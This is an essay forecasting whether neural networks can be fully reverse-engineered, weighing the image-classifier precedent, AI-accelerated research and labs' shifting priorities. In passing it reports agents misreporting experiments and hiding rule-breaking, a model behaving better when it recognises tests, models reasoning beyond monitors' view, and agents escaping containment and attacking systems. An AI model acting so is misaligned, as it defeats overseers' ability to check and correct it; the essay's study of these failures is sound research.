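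Features and tools that carry over from one model to the next would reduce this problem. So would methods that study a model's own neurons, because they don't need a new sparse autoencoder for each release. Changes in model design make the problem worse, as mixture-of-experts layers already have. AI that speeds up interpretability would presumably speed up the development of new models too, so k could be high for a fixed model but much lower for current models.

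### One past case, chosen in hindsight

People discuss image classifiers as a precedent partly because the work went well. Sevilla and Erdil explain how this can distort a forecast. If a record of earthquakes starts at the first known earthquake, it is certain to contain at least one, so the first shows only that earthquakes can happen. They recommend leaving the first one out of the count. Applying this rule strictly to vision would remove the only success and reduce m from 1 to 0.

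That would be too harsh here. Olah chose vision in 2019, seven years before the retrained InceptionV1, so the 2026 result can't have influenced his choice. But he chose it because it had already gone better than expected, and early progress makes later success more likely. The claimed success also led to the renewed interest in the comparison since October 2026. If Cammarata had found the retrained network as messy as the original, few people would be citing vision as a model for language. A fair count would give the success a weight between zero and one.

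Another way to reduce the bias is to add cases that nobody chose for their success. Suppose eight years have passed without anyone fully explaining a go program. Adding those years raises E to 27.9 and lowers the chance at k = 1 from 29% to 22% if vision's result counts, or from 11% to 8% if it doesn't. But hardly anyone seems to have tried with go, so counting all eight years overstates the evidence. A proper reference class would list several kinds of network and the labour spent on each, but no such list appears to exist.

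### How much faster AI could make the work

The speed factor k is the average speed of research over the whole period, relative to its past speed, so it can be large even if little changes at first. If research continued at its old speed for a year and then doubled in speed each year, the five years would equal 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 years of past work, so k would be 31/5 = 6.2.

AI agents already do part of the work, including writing the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, whereas people once needed months to study ten curve detectors. Goodfire expects that adding computing power will eventually increase understanding reliably. The company sells such work and has an interest in saying so, but describing single neurons already seems to have sped up by far more than a factor of five.

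The best evidence on whole research projects comes from a neighbouring field. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score.

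The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, scores 0.2/0.5 = 40%. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by mastering a single test.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to design a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so one human hour cost as much as about 37 agent hours.

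Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents in two ways. Each person submitted one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so part of it is luck. Still, the agents' top methods improved behaviour on unseen tests and on larger models, which luck alone wouldn't explain. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

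The agents in this experiment always had a score showing how well they were doing. Much of interpretability has no such score, and AI looks weaker there. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had clear preferences on all 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

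The sample is small, so the 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Those pairs account for about 51 of its 55 correct answers, so it must have been right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers its question. This fault could be easy to correct, so slightly different models or instructions might do better than 60%.

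Models do better when measured results, rather than an expert's opinion, determine who was right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight problems in AI development. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best human attempt on each problem. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

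If interpretability depended only on choosing experiments, this trend would take k past 5 within about four months. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. Their second measure, the quality of the final result regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and hasn't accelerated. That slower trend is probably the better guide to level 4, because no expert has reached that level and getting to a known result sooner isn't enough.

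Other studies of research judgement also give mixed results. *rTaste* (2026) cites work in which models could predict which of two published ideas would do better on a benchmark, and other work in which models judging the soundness of proposals were strongly biased towards approval. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with the papers that a research community went on to write. Experts assessed the AI proposals that matched no human paper and the human papers that matched no AI proposal, without knowing which were which. They judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. This suggests the unmatched AI proposals weren't simply good ideas that people had overlooked.

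### The work that still needs checking

The slowest part of a project limits how much the whole project can speed up. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original, so k is about 3.6. If people still have to do half the work, k is only 1.8. Reaching k = 5 with a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about 89% of the work.

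Checking is the part most likely to stay slow. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have switched off parts of a network to test an explanation when their code had not done so. The speaker's own system checks whether agents followed their plan, whether their experiments give the same result when repeated, and whether the findings extend to new cases. But that system is also made up of AI agents, and there is no established way to check them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, including some in which an agent hid that it had broken a rule.

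Honest mistakes could be harder to catch than cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI intends harm. The risk is greatest for tasks without a clear standard of success. In interpretability, one such error would be a plausible description of the wrong mechanism. Even with the tiny group-operation networks, human researchers published two accounts before a third team showed that both had missed something.

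Level 4 has one advantage here, because half of Goh's test is easy to automate. A program can replace a network with its explanation and measure the loss of accuracy, which would give agents a score to improve, as in Chen's experiment. The other half is whether people can understand the explanation. An agent that rewrote a language model as millions of lines of code with sensible variable names might get a perfect score for accuracy without helping anyone understand how the model works. Until someone finds a reliable way to score understanding, people will have to read the explanations, and a k of 2 or 3 will be easier to defend than 5.

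## Forecasts already on record and how they have fared

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of the few people in the field who have put dates on their hopes for interpretability. In April 2025 he wrote that he would "bet strongly" on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). He also announced a nearer goal for Anthropic, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

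The scan he described would have a high chance of finding many kinds of fault, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power, or a weakness that lets users get around safety training. It might need only levels 1 and 2, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without explaining every cell. His bet is therefore easier to win than one on level 4, so the earlier estimates of 11% and 29% for level 4 don't apply to it.

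Amodei based the bet mainly on a year of fast progress with language models. In early 2024 researchers couldn't trace the steps a model took or pick out millions of concepts inside it, and a year later they could do both. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team gave a model a fault and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. But Anthropic had found only 30 million features in one commercial model, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. By that estimate, the features covered about 3% of the model's concepts at best.

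He worried that AI would advance faster than the tools for inspecting it. He thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the earliest date for the scan. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two over China and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability, but by his own dates even a two-year lead would have been too short to close the gap.

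AI has since advanced about as fast as Amodei feared. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers now need to slow down, and it proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Interpretability is not one of the five, although Amodei still thinks keeping control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it. His forecast about the scan runs until 2035.

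### Anthropic's goal for 2027

"By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, so Anthropic has either less than a month or nearly 13 months left. In February 2026, the company also set a smaller goal with a clearer date. It planned that by 1 October it would use interpretability when assessing new models, in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", according to its archive of former safety goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic had high confidence in the other parts of the assessments but only moderate confidence in this one, and warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

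On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal. The company said in its update that interpretability had become an important part of the assessments, and that all recent system cards, the reports published with new models, include evidence from it. Anthropic had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it intended. The update doesn't measure how much interpretability added to the assessments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) now contains no interpretability goal with a target date, and the company says it is reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective.

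Another goal on the same roadmap was much easier to score than "meaningful signal" because its results could be counted. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of people in its reward programme. It compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other.

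At least one good example of such a signal predates Anthropic's goal. Neel Nanda, Smith and their colleagues describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misbehaviour rate of 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests, but had also become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%, so anyone who had looked only at its original answers would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

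The 2027 goal is much harder, because "most model problems" includes the ones nobody knows about. If an auditor finds eight of the ten faults that a company has already noticed in a model, and the model has 20 others that nobody has found, the auditor has found 80% of the known faults but only 27% (8 of 30) of all of them. Exercises with planted faults avoid this problem because the organisers know what they planted, though such faults may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

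The evidence so far doesn't suggest that Anthropic is close to its goal. In the 2026 auditing experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, tools for reading activations gave AI agents no clear advantage over behavioural tests. Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal if the deadline is the start of 2027, and would need a big improvement to meet it by the end of that year.

### An interpretable GPT-1

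In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for trying to understand networks fully and suggests that researchers could get to an interpretable version of GPT-1. He expects a lot of progress in the next few years but gives no date, and he concedes that full understanding might not be possible.

Gao's main evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. The "Mary and John" circuit of 2022 uses 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. In OpenAI's transformers with most weights set to zero, about six channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The comparison favours the newer work because OpenAI trained new models to be simple, whereas the 2022 team explained an existing model. Gao also admits that neurons and connections randomly chosen from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in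 the published circuits.

He proposes measuring progress with two kinds of test. One replaces a model's activations with predictions from written explanations of its features. The other checks that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. In both, the model should work as well as before. Every existing method scored "precisely zero" on the strictest tests he and his colleagues could think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He considers the zero scores healthy because they leave plenty of room to improve. But researchers have little reason to attempt the strict tests, since they don't want to publish a score of zero.

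A year later, researchers have made some progress on both of Gao's weak points. In November 2026, Goodfire tested neuron descriptions in a limited version of his first test, covering one neuron at a time. Researchers can now explain many of the individual weights in sparse transformers. But nobody appears to have produced an interpretable GPT-1.

One commenter on Gao's post thinks the goal is unattainable because the world is very detailed, a language model absorbs much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. Taking one question at a time doesn't solve the problem, because to be sure why a model refused a request, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer.

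This is a good argument against complete understanding by one person, but a weaker one against Olah's idea of translating the network into readable code. No engineer knows every line of the Linux kernel, but a large group can maintain it because each person understands a part. A program could then test the whole translation against the original network, as Goh proposed. The commenter's point about hidden structure would still apply to inputs the test didn't include.

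### How these forecasts use image classifiers

Eric Ho of Goodfire wrote a third hopeful piece, *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025). He observes that computer vision, language processing and image generation all went from academic curiosities to important technologies within a few years once people scaled them up. He says interpretability has barely begun to scale, and guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on it full time.

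Ho's precedent is how quickly vision networks became accurate, which is different from how quickly people came to understand them. Accuracy improved quickly partly because every team could compare its network with the others on the same labelled photographs. Interpretability has no equivalent, since researchers still disagree after more than a decade about how to score a heat map, and the strictest tests of circuits can't rank methods that all score zero.

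His comparison with biology is better. A biologist works with indirect and imperfect measurements, while an interpretability researcher can record every activation in a network and repeat an experiment as often as the computing budget allows. He adds that Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Scientific models like this are useful for testing interpretability methods because biologists already know many of the right answers, much as Olah's team used drawn curves to check the curve detectors.

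| Forecast | Deadline | Use of image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April 2025 | 2027 for Anthropic's goal, 2030 to 2035 for the scan | Describes the work of 2014 to 2020 as history |
| Goodfire, 2025 | None | Cites how fast computer vision advanced |
| Gao, December 2025 | None | None |
| Cammarata, October 2026 | None | Re-examines and retrains InceptionV1 |

Only Cammarata's hopes depend on research explaining image classifiers, so Olah's 2019 argument has had little influence on the forecasts that people can check. If Amodei loses his bet, that will be stronger evidence against his reading of progress on language models than against the precedent from vision research.

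Several tools from the same decade disappointed. Heat maps failed basic checks, generated images were less helpful than ordinary photographs, and sparse autoencoders lost to simple probes. These failures give sceptics good reason to doubt the next tool that produces attractive pictures. However, researchers also explained the curve circuit from its weights and rebuilt it. The failures matter most to someone who wants a reliable fault detector, but the curve circuit is more relevant to whether trained weights can be understood at all.

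### The sceptics' predictions

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025 he thought this "hasn't really panned out", according to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post that quotes him at length. He saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

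His more modest target, in Wiblin's summary, was to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time. How much protection this gives depends on whether the tool keeps missing the same things.

Suppose the concept of hiding a mistake is active in a model at three separate moments. If the tool has a 90% chance of recognising the concept each time, and the misses are independent, it will miss all three only once in 1,000 cases (0.1³). But if the concept is among the 10% that the tool can't read at all, it will miss every one. For a concept chosen at random, the chance of missing all three is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 10%. Watching for longer hardly helps, because most of the risk comes from the concepts the tool can't read.

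Nothing since 2025 has contradicted Nanda's view about guarantees. Cammarata's figure of 90% readable poles counts units that have a description. Although it sounds like the target Nanda had in mind, it doesn't show how many of the concepts in use at a given moment a monitor would detect.

Many sceptics also predict that simpler methods will do any useful job better than interpretability. They have mostly been right when people know in advance what to look for. For example, trained classifiers usually beat Shone and Dunlap's neurons at detecting harmful text. Nanda's team had predicted that detectors built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar text, but this was largely false. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the best method needed only a single pair of contrasting prompts to find the representation of being tested, and autoencoders, which researchers had worked on for years,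 did no better.

The prediction has been less accurate when nobody knows what to look for. Smith, Nanda and their colleagues still recommend autoencoders for finding unexpected things, such as a goal someone has hidden in a model. Neurons also helped Shone and Dunlap's auditor find hidden behaviours. The Sonnet 4.5 result partly supports both sides, because the method was very simple but used the model's internals, after ordinary behavioural testing had stopped working.

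### Two laboratories change direction

Laboratories also show what they expect by how they assign their researchers. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. A year later Anthropic's team, which had pursued the same aim for longer than most, reported a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic science, including studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

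One explanation is that full understanding looks too hard. DeepMind's team was open about this. It was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and described near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach". It listed five obstacles, which look somewhat different after another year:

- Models may spread features across several layers through superposition. The 2026 work on neurons makes this look less serious for MLPs, though connections between neurons can still interfere.
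- Autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Researchers can avoid these by studying a model's own neurons.
- Models that are interpretable by design cost too much to train at full size. OpenAI's sparse transformers are still small.
- AI agents now work through long chains of text, conversation and use of other software, which makes their behaviour much more complicated than a single prediction. Attribution graphs still explain one token at a time.
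- Networks repair themselves during experiments. Suppose a component adds 2 to the score for an answer. When a researcher switches it off, a later component adds 1.5 more than usual, so the score falls by only 0.5 and the first component looks a quarter as important as it is.

Two of the five obstacles have therefore shrunk, if the recent results on neurons hold up. The team never ruled out that the ambitious approach could work with more time. It called reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and argued that an additional researcher would usually achieve more elsewhere.

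The other explanation, and the first reason Lindsey gives, is that near-term safety work has become more urgent. Safety researchers rely heavily on reading what a model writes while it works through a problem. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, researchers will have to examine their activations.

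Real incidents have added to the demand. According to Lindsey, Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and his team has worked hard to find out why. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also describes a summer of revelations that groups of AI agents had escaped containment and disrupted the public internet, often without their developers noticing. In 2020, no image classifier was causing an emergency, which is partly why Olah's team could spend months on ten curve detectors.

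Urgency alone could explain a large shift. Counting the vision result as a success gives level 4 a 29% chance within five years, but only about 10% within 18 months. A laboratory manager could accept the hopeful 29% figure and still move people to work that would produce results sooner.

But the shifts do suggest that neither laboratory expects to fully understand its models soon. If either thought it could do so within 18 months, it would have a strong reason to finish, because a full explanation would also help with monitoring and investigations. This doesn't mean the goal is hopeless. The two decisions also aren't independent evidence, because DeepMind's team presented the Sonnet 4.5 work by Lindsey's team as its main example of the new approach, and people at both laboratories read and comment on each other's plans.

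Some people still support the ambitious goal. Gao argued for it while working at OpenAI, though he was giving his personal opinion. The talks with Goodfire that The Information reported suggest that OpenAI's leaders are interested too. Their efforts matter more in a small field. If Ho was right that the whole field had fewer than 150 full-time researchers, and 50 of them moved from ambitious projects to short-term safety work, those projects would lose more than a third of their labour, and the pessimists' forecast would be more likely to come true.
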